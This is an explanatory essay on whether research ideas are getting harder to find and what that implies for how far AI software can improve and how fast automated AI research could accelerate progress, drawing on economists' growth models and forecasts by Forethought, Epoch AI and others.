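Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result for chips depends on how an idea's effect is measured. Bloom's team assumed that an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, each researcher was about 64,000 times as productive in 2014 as in 1971, because chips were gaining about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year with 18 times as many researchers.

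The critics also found that Bloom's team used different units for different fields. The team measured progress against disease in years of life, because life expectancy tends to rise by steady amounts, but measured crop yields in percentages, although they rise by steady amounts too. If economists always choose the unit in which progress looks constant, measured output can't change, and the result depends only on how many researchers they count.

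In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues agreed that ideas have no natural unit and said their question was whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If a quantity rises by fixed amounts while research grows exponentially, that strengthens their conclusion. The reply also applies to AI, because AI researchers measure efficiency in multiples. But it means that the paper's title overstates the result, since the data don't show how hard it is to have an idea in the ordinary sense.

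### Disputes over who counts as a researcher

The figure of 18 includes all the research at the main chip companies, some of which had nothing to do with semiconductors. Bloom's team also made a narrower count, which grew only eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then show how further assumptions could remove the rest:

- Half of the remaining growth might have gone into other semiconductor products, such as solar cells and sensors, which leaves a factor of 4.
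- The most talented engineers might have moved into software, making the average chip researcher a quarter as productive, which leaves a factor of 1.
- Ageing, bureaucratic companies might have halved what their researchers achieve, in which case ideas have become twice as easy to find.

The critics present this as a hypothetical exercise and consider it very unlikely that the number of researchers per doubling stayed constant. Only the first assumption corrects the researcher count. The other two accept that companies needed more people but explain the increase differently. Bloom's team argued that wages already adjust for talent, because less able researchers earn less, but the critics say the team gave no evidence that pay tracks ability closely enough.

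The estimate for the whole economy is less reliable than the one for chips, because recessions, regulation and badly run companies also affect total factor productivity. US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970. These declines don't show that either country lost technical knowledge.

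### Ideas that don't turn into growth

Research could also be as productive as ever while its results bring less growth. The post *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. This may be because the engine has a built-in limit or because the car is going uphill.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tested this in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), using patents as a direct measure of ideas. They matched patents to American firms of every size from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per dollar of research had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10% typically got about 2.6% more patents. By the mid-2010s, it got 4.8% more. Firms whose patents grew faster continued to see faster growth in sales per worker, but average growth in sales per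 worker from everything other than patents declined.

The number of breakthrough patents per dollar also rose, which suggests that the increase wasn't just in trivial patents. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that the problem lies in markets, where less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

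As Fort and colleagues acknowledge, patents cover only some ideas, and the more important ideas may be unpatented. Among publicly traded companies, which earlier studies relied on, ordinary patents per dollar did fall. In any case, markets can't explain much of the result for chips, because anyone can count the transistors on a chip without looking at its maker's sales. Measuring the compute needed to train a model to a given score doesn't require sales data either.

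### New fields

A single field can run into diminishing returns while research as a whole does not. Nicholas Bloom himself said in an interview that progress on the wheel or the horse and cart was bound to slow, and that the question was whether enough new fields would appear to make up for it. A study of the vacuum tubes in early computers would have missed the transistors that replaced them.

People in a field have often failed to foresee such changes. Mastroianni (2022), in *Ideas aren't getting harder to find*, quotes the physicist Albert Michelson, who expected future discoveries "in the sixth place of decimals" shortly before relativity and quantum theory. In 1873 a surgeon thought that surgery had nearly reached its limits. Mastroianni adds that old ideas look obvious in hindsight and new ones always feel hard to find, so people in every period would feel that the easy discoveries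 were gone.

These examples give good reason to distrust the feeling that a field is finished, though Mastroianni collected only failed predictions. They don't contradict the figures for chips, because physics could have had most of its discoveries ahead of it in 1890 and still have needed more physicists for each new one.

### The growth equation

Economists often describe the relation between research and progress with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995:

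dA/dt = S^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. S is research input, such as the number of effective researchers, and dA/dt is how fast A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, S^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers, because some of them duplicate the work of others.

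The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size can keep up the same percentage growth forever, as in a 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer. If β is above 0, the team's percentage growth shrinks over time. The amount it adds each year still rises if β is below 1, stays the same if β is 1, and falls if β is above 1.

This clears up the dispute over units by showing that Bloom's team and their critics were describing the same history. If λ is 1, the chip data imply a β of about 0.207. Since the growth rate was constant, the number of transistors also rose about 1.16 million-fold. Each researcher's contribution should then have fallen 18-fold in percentage terms (1.16 million to the power 0.207) and risen about 64,000-fold in transistors (1.16 million to the power 0.793).

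### Steady progress from growing effort

Suppose research input grows at a constant rate. The growth rate of technology, S^λ / A^β, stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so

λ × (growth rate of S) = β × (growth rate of A).

Technology therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research input. This ratio, called the returns to research or r, is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2 and research input grows by 10% a year, technology grows by 20% a year.

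The number of chip researchers grew 18-fold over 43 years, doubling about every ten years. The number of transistors on a chip doubled five times per decade, so r was about 5, or about 7 with the narrower count of researchers. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* puts β for the whole economy at around 3. If λ is 1, r is only about a third, so research input has to double three times for productivity to double once. Forecasters have since tried to estimate r for AI software.

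Ideas can thus get harder to find while progress stays steady or speeds up. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* points out that growth has accelerated over most of human history, which suggests that people's ability to find ideas usually improved faster than ideas got harder to find.

If research input stops growing, percentage growth falls towards zero, but technology never stops improving. With λ and β both equal to 1, each doubling takes a constant team twice as long as the one before, as in the series of discoveries worth 1 + 1/k each.

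The equation has no ceiling, so a good fit to past data can't show that a field has none. If a field were approaching a ceiling, β would seem to rise over time. Fort and colleagues complain that economists can match any history by choosing a new β for each period or industry, which makes the equation hard to refute.

Data from steady growth also determine only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 gives an r of 5, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. But if research input rose 100-fold overnight, progress would at first be 100 times as fast under the first pair and only 10 times as fast under the second. Chip companies never expanded that abruptly, so their history doesn't show which pair is closer to the truth.

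### Searching at random

The equation doesn't explain why ideas get harder to find. In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum offered an explanation in which each research attempt is a random draw and people use only the best result so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) works out what follows for different kinds of draws.

The thousandth draw has a one in a thousand chance of setting a record, because each of the thousand is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of records after N draws is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. This is about 7.5 after a thousand draws and 14.4 after a million, so the last 999,000 draws produce about seven records. The calculation is the same whether or not there is an upper limit on how good a draw can be, so the growing rarity of records in such a search is not evidence of a ceiling.

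The size of the improvements does depend on the distribution of the draws. The table shows the expected value of the best draw for three distributions. In the first, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the second, an exponential distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x), so it falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time x increases by 1. In the third, a power law, the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² for values above 1.

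| Number of draws | Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 14.4 | 1,772 |

Increasing the number of draws, N, from a thousand to a million improves the best result by 0.1% in the first case. In the second case, the best result nearly doubles because it grows like the natural logarithm of N. In the third, it rises 32-fold because it grows like the square root of N. Other power laws give other powers of N.

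Only the first distribution has a finite stock of discoveries in the strong sense. In that case, a searcher could keep finding improvements forever, from 0.999 to 0.9999 and beyond, but together they would be worth less than 0.1%. The other two distributions have no ceiling, though progress with the exponential distribution is so slow that it could easily seem to have one.

Kortum found that when the quality of draws follows a power law, steadily growing research produces steady percentage growth, as happened with chips. In that model β is the exponent of the power law, which was 2 in the table. The chip figure of about 0.2 is hard to believe for random search, because about a quarter of all draws would have to be at least 1,000 times as good as the worst. Chip designers must have done something better than draw repeatedly from the same pool. Earlier discoveries may have made later searches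 more productive, as when engineers use existing chips to design the next ones.

### Combining ingredients

Another economist, Martin Weitzman, suggested in 1998 that researchers make new ideas by combining old ones. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly that progress is soon limited by how many of them people can develop and test, rather than by how many exist. The economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream".

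Jones combined this idea with Kortum's random draws. Each of N ingredients is either in a recipe or not, so there are 2^N recipes, and each recipe's quality is a random draw. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and twenty give about a million. If quality follows the exponential distribution in the table, the best recipe has an expected value of about 7.5 with ten ingredients, 14.4 with twenty and 28 with forty. Doubling the number of ingredients roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, so steady growth in ingredients gives steady growth in quality without requiring quality to follow a power law.

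If quality instead follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, it grows at only half the rate of the ingredients. With some distributions that have even fewer excellent recipes, steady growth in ingredients adds only a fixed amount of quality each year. If excellent recipes are slightly more common than in the exponential case, growth can speed up without limit. If quality has a maximum, new ingredients only bring the best recipe closer to it. The rate of progress therefore depends on how common extremely good ideas are, and researchers have the least evidence about those because they haven't found most of them.

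The calculation also assumes that researchers learn the quality of every recipe that a new ingredient makes possible. The 36 innovations that Barnett found in two AI models from 2024 could form about 69 billion combinations, and nobody could afford to train a large model on each. Researchers would have to guess which to try, and a good method of guessing might help them more than another ingredient would.

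The power-law model predicts that the average record improves on the previous one by a constant percentage, while the exponential model predicts that it adds a constant amount. Under the exponential model, percentage gains therefore shrink, and steady growth requires more and more records. Jones argues that rising numbers of patents and scientific papers support the exponential model. The NanoGPT speedrun seems to fit the power law better, since the average gain per record hardly changed from January 2025 to May 2026. But that was one contest with 60 records, and it became much busier over the period.

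### The burden of knowledge in AI papers

Ideas may also get harder to find because researchers have to learn more before they can contribute. Economists call this the burden of knowledge. Evidence from other fields includes larger teams, narrower specialization, longer reference lists and inventors who are older when they first succeed.

In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) looked for two of these signs in AI. The study used 5,186 papers published between 1983 and 2023 in 12 long-running journals and conferences, plus 1,422 arXiv preprints with more than 15 citations each. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose over time, and rose faster among the preprints. Earlier studies had found similar trends in mathematics and economics.

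This is weak evidence that AI research has become harder. A reader of the study suggested that graduate students now have to publish more papers and can do so by joining each other's projects. Longer reference lists could also reflect changing customs. The same reader thought that the number of AI papers had probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look easier to find. Harrison conceded that the original wording was too strong and said the results added a little to better evidence from other fields, where academic customs matter less. One example is the growth of teams behind patents.

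The choice of papers is another weakness. The study left out the conference now called NeurIPS, where researchers presented both AlexNet and the Transformer, because its database held only 48 of the conference's papers. Unlike the work on mathematics and economics, it also didn't separate newcomers from established researchers. If senior researchers write with larger teams, an ageing field would show the same trend even if nobody had more to learn.

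Unlike the other explanations, the burden of knowledge comes from the limits of human readers. Harrison suggests that it wouldn't slow an advanced AI that could read every relevant paper almost instantly. Such an AI would still have to find good ideas among bad ones. If AI research resembles Kortum's random search, each new record would take more attempts than the last, however much the AI had read.

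## Estimates of how far AI software can still improve

The economists' growth equation has no ceiling, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI software could still improve. A few researchers have tried to estimate the ceiling directly by comparing AI training with human learning, then guessing how much better than a human a machine could learn. One such estimate is that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million to ten quadrillion.

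### The gap to human learning

That range comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper's estimate starts when AI systems take over AI research, at which point a company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. "Software" here means everything except compute, including data and training methods.

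Davidson and Houlden suppose that developers train this AI with 10²⁸ FLOP. They estimate that a human brain uses 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 30 years. If the trained AI gets as much done per FLOP as a human expert, it has needed 10,000 times as much compute, or four orders of magnitude more, to learn equally well. Because both figures are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden give a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

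### Seven ways to beat the brain

They then list seven ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Source of improvement | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 | The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | An AI expert spends at most eight hours a day learning things that matter for AI research |
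| Better data | 3 to 300 | People learn faster from excellent teachers, and AI could prepare better material still |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3 to 100 | Signals in the brain travel slowly, and each synapse adjusts using only nearby information |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | People differ a lot in ability |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | Evolution searches blindly and makes mistakes |
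| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | People have to cooperate through language, while copies of an AI could share their internal states |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 7,000, or roughly four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives about 90 trillion, or roughly fourteen. Davidson and Houlden thought fourteen was extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to ten. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

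Forethought estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over research. It describes this as 6 to 16 years' worth of AI progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. But it also assumes that half of recent progress came from more compute, so software alone would take 12 to 32 years to advance that far at its recent pace. Measured from 2025, the range is 9 to 19 orders of magnitude.

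### What the orders of magnitude measure

The estimate is about how capable an AI could become with a fixed amount of training compute, not how little compute developers would need to reproduce the AI they already have. The second reading would be absurd at the top of the range, where a reduction of sixteen orders of magnitude would take 10²⁸ FLOP down to 10¹² FLOP, which a modern AI chip performs in about a thousandth of a second.

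At the estimated ceiling, 10²⁸ FLOP would be as useful as up to 10⁴⁴ FLOP with the original software. On today's chips, 10⁴⁴ FLOP would use as much energy as the sun gives off in about seven hours, so nobody will ever check this by training the less efficient model. The estimate also assumes that each doubling of effective compute keeps improving AI as much as it has in recent years. If it doesn't, software efficiency could still rise by many orders of magnitude but improve AI only a little.

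Davidson and Houlden acknowledge the objection that nobody has seen gains as large as those they estimate. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and found no examples of much larger gains. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it measures the compute needed to reproduce an old ability, and that kind of gain probably has a much closer limit than other software gains.

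### An earlier estimate of 13

Six months earlier, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that AI software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, compared with a midpoint of 11 in the later work. They started from GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, and assumed that OpenAI would train it with 10²⁹ FLOP, which put it five orders of magnitude behind human learning. They then added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, for a total of 9 to 17.

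Half of the difference between 13 and 11 comes from assuming ten times as much training compute at the start, and the other half comes from raising the upper end of the range for improvements on the brain. Since both estimates use the same list of improvements, their rough agreement is no evidence that either is right. Oddly, the method also gives the first AI researcher more room for improvement the more wasteful it turns out to be.

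Despite their paper's title, Davidson and colleagues use physical limits only in their estimates for hardware. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. They assume about ten erasures per FLOP, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so ordinary computing could become about three million times as energy-efficient. No comparable law limits how much a program can learn from a given amount of arithmetic, and the known floor on prediction loss limits only how well a model can predict text.

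### How much the guesses matter

Forethought estimates that a better learning algorithm would give a gain of "maybe 3-30X", though it concedes that the size is hard to know. Its example of evolution's mistakes is a nerve in the giraffe that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. This is good evidence that evolution leaves room for improvement, but not that the gain would be 30X rather than 1.5X or 3,000X.

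Small changes to the low ends of the factors greatly affect their product. If every factor in the table could be as small as 1.5, the low end of the product would be 17 instead of about 7,000. A supporter of the finite-stock argument could then put the remaining improvement at little more than one order of magnitude, if they also thought that AI would already learn about as efficiently as people. Someone who expected large surprises could just as easily add five orders of magnitude to the high end.

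The largest factor, more data, looks better supported because it comes from a formula. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind found that a model uses its compute best with about 20 tokens per parameter. The brain has about 100,000 synapses for each piece of data a person reads or hears, so by this standard it is far too big for its data. Tamay Besiroglu, who also worked on the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, calculated that a network with a better ratio of data to parameters could match the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

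This is hard to believe, because the formula implies that the network matching the brain would have roughly 300 million parameters, a fifth as many as the full version of GPT-2, and would train on about 6 billion tokens. No network that small, trained on so little data, comes close to human ability. The brain must therefore learn far more from each piece of data than the formula allows, so the formula can't be used to estimate how much more data would help it. Forethought acknowledges that the best ratio of data to parameters might be completely different for a brain.

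In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes that brains generalise well from little data because they have vastly more connections than the data seem to require. Gwern suggests training AI the same way, using enormous networks, small and varied datasets, and very large adjustments during training. If this is right, some of what Forethought counts as waste is part of how people learn.

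### A million times more data

A second way to measure the gap is to compare how well people and AI models learn from little data, known as sample efficiency. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years are counted as practice.

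The million-fold gap in data is compatible with Forethought's smaller gap of 10,000, because the brain does more computation per word. Dividing the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP by 200 million words gives 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per word. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters, Patel's rough figure for today's largest, takes about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per token, or 170 times less. The million-fold gap in data therefore shrinks to a gap of about 6,000 in compute. However, this calculation counts all of the brain's computation as language processing, including what it uses for seeing and walking.

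One objection is that evolution did part of the learning in advance. Patel replies that the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored anything like a trained network. It could have stored a good learning rule and good goals for learning, which would still leave AI researchers something fairly compact to find. Forethought puts the genome's description of the brain's learning algorithm at no more than about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

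Counting what people see and feel would raise their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and remove most of the gap. But people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this information and are just as intelligent, so sensory data probably isn't what makes human learning efficient. People also benefit from culture. A student can learn calculus in a year because others spent centuries inventing it and improving how it is taught. Language models get much of the same benefit from their training text, so it is unclear whether culture helps people or models more.

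Larger models also need less data, so the gap between models and people could come from size rather than an undiscovered idea. Patel tests this with the formula from Hoffmann's team. When a model's size and data are in the best proportion, limited size and limited data add about equally to the avoidable loss. Making the model infinitely large removes only the part due to size, which would let developers reach the same loss with about a tenth of the data. That saving is far short of a factor of a million, so Patel concludes that people are on a different curve. The calculation is sound for present methods. It undermines Forethought's largest factor but supports the idea that a much better learning method exists.

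### Whether pre-training is the right thing to compare

*I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, a reply to Patel's essay, accepts the gap but argues that it measures "the wrong loop". Pre-training is hugely wasteful, but developers do it only once and can then reuse the model. One could instead measure how quickly the finished model learns something new. A good model can often use an unfamiliar notation after a single example, much as an educated adult would.

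Patel's essay contains a partial answer. Educated people can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but companies still pay hundreds of experts to write examples of each new skill for models that have finished pre-training. A model also loses what it learns from an example in its instructions when the conversation ends.

Making such learning permanent is difficult. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, said in a September 2026 conversation that models start to lose older abilities after hundreds of small updates on new examples (Zhang's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese transcript). Reinforcement learning changes the model very little, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge.

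Reinforcement learning looks extremely inefficient by another measure too. A model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the gain on the longest reasoning at less than 0.0001 bits per token. In the same September conversation, Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, argued more favourably that this one bit tells the model what matters, whether its answer was right, while copying a worked example forces it to match every word, most of which don't matter. Counting bits therefore overstates the waste, though a method that also identified which step went wrong would presumably learn faster.

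Patel doesn't treat the gap as a lasting barrier. In the June essay, Patel described the AI companies' plan as automating AI research first and leaving sample efficiency to the automated researchers. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) adds that public training data has improved mainly through better ways of filtering and generating text, which is work for machine learning researchers. It also suggests ways to test learning directly, such as measuring how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen.

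### Three researchers on the ceiling

In September, Patel spoke with O'Neill, Millidge and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. He published the conversation as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), subtitled "We're nowhere near the ceiling." Patel asked what technical reason could most plausibly keep the world from having superintelligent AI by 2036.

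O'Neill thought the room for improvement depended on how far today's approach, a Transformer with reinforcement learning, is from the best "learner you could have on a chip". O'Neill compared AI to Moore's law, where a smooth trend depended on many separate inventions. If the next necessary invention is too different from present methods, perhaps even requiring researchers to abandon neural networks, language models might never find it, however many of them work on the problem, and progress would level off.

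In O'Neill's scenario, AI stagnates while a great deal remains undiscovered, because the best possible learner is too far away for present systems to find. The finite-stock argument instead attributes stagnation to running out of discoveries. A plateau would look the same from outside under either explanation. When Patel asked whether the missing invention would be harder than anything since 2012, O'Neill replied that anyone who knew the answer would almost know how to make the invention.

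Millidge thought a plateau would be surprising, because AI was already close to overtaking people and progress would have to level off before it did. Millidge considered strict regulation a likelier cause of delay. Patel gave chess as a precedent. Chess programs' ratings rose steadily for decades, but experts went abruptly from always beating them to never beating them, because human skill spans only a small part of the rating scale.

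Schulman talked more about the weaknesses people keep finding in models than about how far models can improve. He said people greet each new model as a breakthrough, then find after a month or so that it has poor judgment or can't check its own work, and that this could happen many more times. He also recalled an early belief at OpenAI that predicting the next word would never produce intelligence, because the important parts of a text would be lost among the unimportant ones. Researchers who would soon build language models had badly underestimated how far the method could go.

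### When a near ceiling means a sudden jump

Even the low end of Forethought's range would allow a lot of progress. AI's effective compute grew by about six orders of magnitude in the six years between GPT-2 and o3. Another six, starting from AI that already matches human researchers, would make stagnation unlikely. The finite-stock argument works only if the ceiling is near present ability, and a small number of remaining discoveries doesn't guarantee that.

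If few discoveries remain, progress could instead be abrupt. Byrnes expects a sudden jump from the more brain-like AI that he thinks will replace language models. In his view, few discoveries would separate its first working version from a ceiling far above human ability.

Suppose the first working version of a piece of AI software is a million times less efficient than the best possible one. Twelve discoveries that each improve efficiency by a factor of about 3.2 would close the gap, and so would a thousand that each improve it by 1.4%. At one discovery a month, twelve would take a year and a thousand would take 83 years. The ceiling is the same in both cases, but the smaller stock of discoveries is more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare.

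Byrnes also expects the new method to need very little hardware. He has guessed that a single gaming GPU could be enough to train a human-level AI. At 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, such a chip would perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP in ten years, roughly 300,000 times less than Forethought assumes for the first automated researcher. AI companies already own far more computing power than one such chip provides, so they could run the new AI on a huge scale as soon as it worked.

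The guess about hardware is the weaker part of this argument. Getting more out of each example usually takes extra computation, such as going over it repeatedly or imagining variations, and by the rough calculation above, the brain uses 170 times as much compute per word as a large model. The expectation that software will approach the ceiling quickly also depends partly on small experiments predicting the results of large ones. They failed to do so when Kaplan's group at OpenAI worked out how big to make its models.

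Reasoning training, the newest method, spread through the industry within about a year. It sped up progress but did not produce the very large jumps that some people had expected. That counts somewhat against Byrnes, though developers added reasoning training to language models that were already powerful, while he predicts that something else will replace those models.

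## Automated AI research and the rising cost of discoveries

If AI software can still improve a millionfold, getting there could take a year or a century, depending partly on who does the research. A company can add human researchers only as fast as it can hire them. If AI systems did the research, every improvement in AI software would let the same chips run more of them, or better ones, so research capacity would grow without hiring. Each new discovery would probably also take more work than the last. Progress would speed up if research capacity grew faster than the work needed for each discovery, and slow down if it didn't.

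### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows.

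Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the example becomes infinite. Eth and Davidson call this kind of runaway progress on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both versions of the example, so that increase alone doesn't rule out an explosion.

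The growth equation that economists use for chips and other technologies covers the general case:

dA/dt = S^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of AI software, S is research input, and λ and β again stand for how well researchers work in parallel and how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, S rises in proportion to A. Leaving out constants, the equation becomes

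dA/dt = A^λ · A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if and only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, a millionfold improvement takes about 11 months in the first case and more than five years in the second.

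### Adding a ceiling

Neither case has a ceiling. In their later paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling by reducing r by a fixed amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. The table's last column applies their rule to the first case, with a ceiling twenty doublings away, which is about a millionfold increase.

| Doubling | Months, r = 1.2 | Months, r = 0.8 | Months, r starts at 1.2 and falls to 0 |
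|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5th | 0.76 | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 10th | 0.54 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 15th | 0.38 | 4.3 | 8.4 |
| 20th | 0.27 | 7.2 | About 24,000 |

With the ceiling, progress can accelerate at first and still come to a stop. Each of the first five doublings takes less time than the one before, but later doublings slow down, and the twentieth takes about 2,000 years.

Under this rule, an r of 1.2 falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, however far away the ceiling is. If r started at 2, progress would accelerate for the first half of the doublings. Davidson and Houlden admit that the rule is very specific and could be too harsh or too lenient. If discoveries stayed just as easy to find until nearly all were gone, progress would keep accelerating almost to the ceiling.

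### Estimates of r

AI systems don't yet do all AI research, but past human research gives some idea of r. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI compared how fast several kinds of software improved with how fast research effort on them grew, measured by the number of researchers.

| Software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best way to use limited resources | 1.1 |
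| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider the image recognition figure the most relevant of these to advanced AI. It ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even by this estimate, progress could fizzle. The range also doesn't account for uncertainty in the number of researchers, whose average ability may have changed as the field grew.

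Eth and Davidson then adjust the figures by judgement. They think r could double if the efficiency estimates included improvements made after the main training run, which are mostly left out, and double again if they included new abilities. This brings r to between 1 and 4. But researchers made all these discoveries while their computing power was growing, and discoveries would probably be harder to make on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson therefore lower the range to between 0.5 and 2.

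Davidson and Houlden later settled on a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after AI takes over research. The adjustments behind this estimate are about as large as the differences they are meant to resolve. The data don't show which column of the table above AI would follow.

### How much progress in a year

Progress can be fast without an explosion. Eth and Davidson describe a case with an r of 0.7 that starts when AI already matches human researchers. The first doubling takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold within a year.

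Davidson and Houlden start their forecast with AI systems that provide 900 times as much research labour as the company's human staff. They expect this to speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32 at first, with a median of 8. Their evidence includes a survey of five AI researchers, whose estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times. They then run many simulations with different values for the initial speed-up, r and the distance to the ceiling.

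| Overall AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to growing compute, so producing three years of overall progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. At eight times the old pace, software would make eight years of progress in one year even if it never accelerated further. The forecast of three years of progress therefore depends heavily on the initial speed-up, while ten years or more also requires r to stay high and the ceiling to be far away. Davidson and Houlden say that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

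### Experiments need chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes compute. If the number of researchers grows but the supply of chips doesn't, researchers may spend most of their time waiting. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. A low elasticity means more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other.

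Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and labour then rises 900-fold while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, research input rises about 240-fold. With an elasticity of 1, which Davidson and Houlden assume, it rises 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it less than doubles, however much labour rises.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour can largely replace compute. In their other model, which accounts for experiments getting more expensive as the leading models get larger, adding labour or compute helps little without more of the other. The data are therefore consistent with either a strong intelligence explosion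 or hardly any acceleration, depending on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why small experiments might be enough. As algorithms improve, each experiment needs less compute, so the same number of chips can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers with plenty of time to think could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them, and stop them as soon as the answer was clear.

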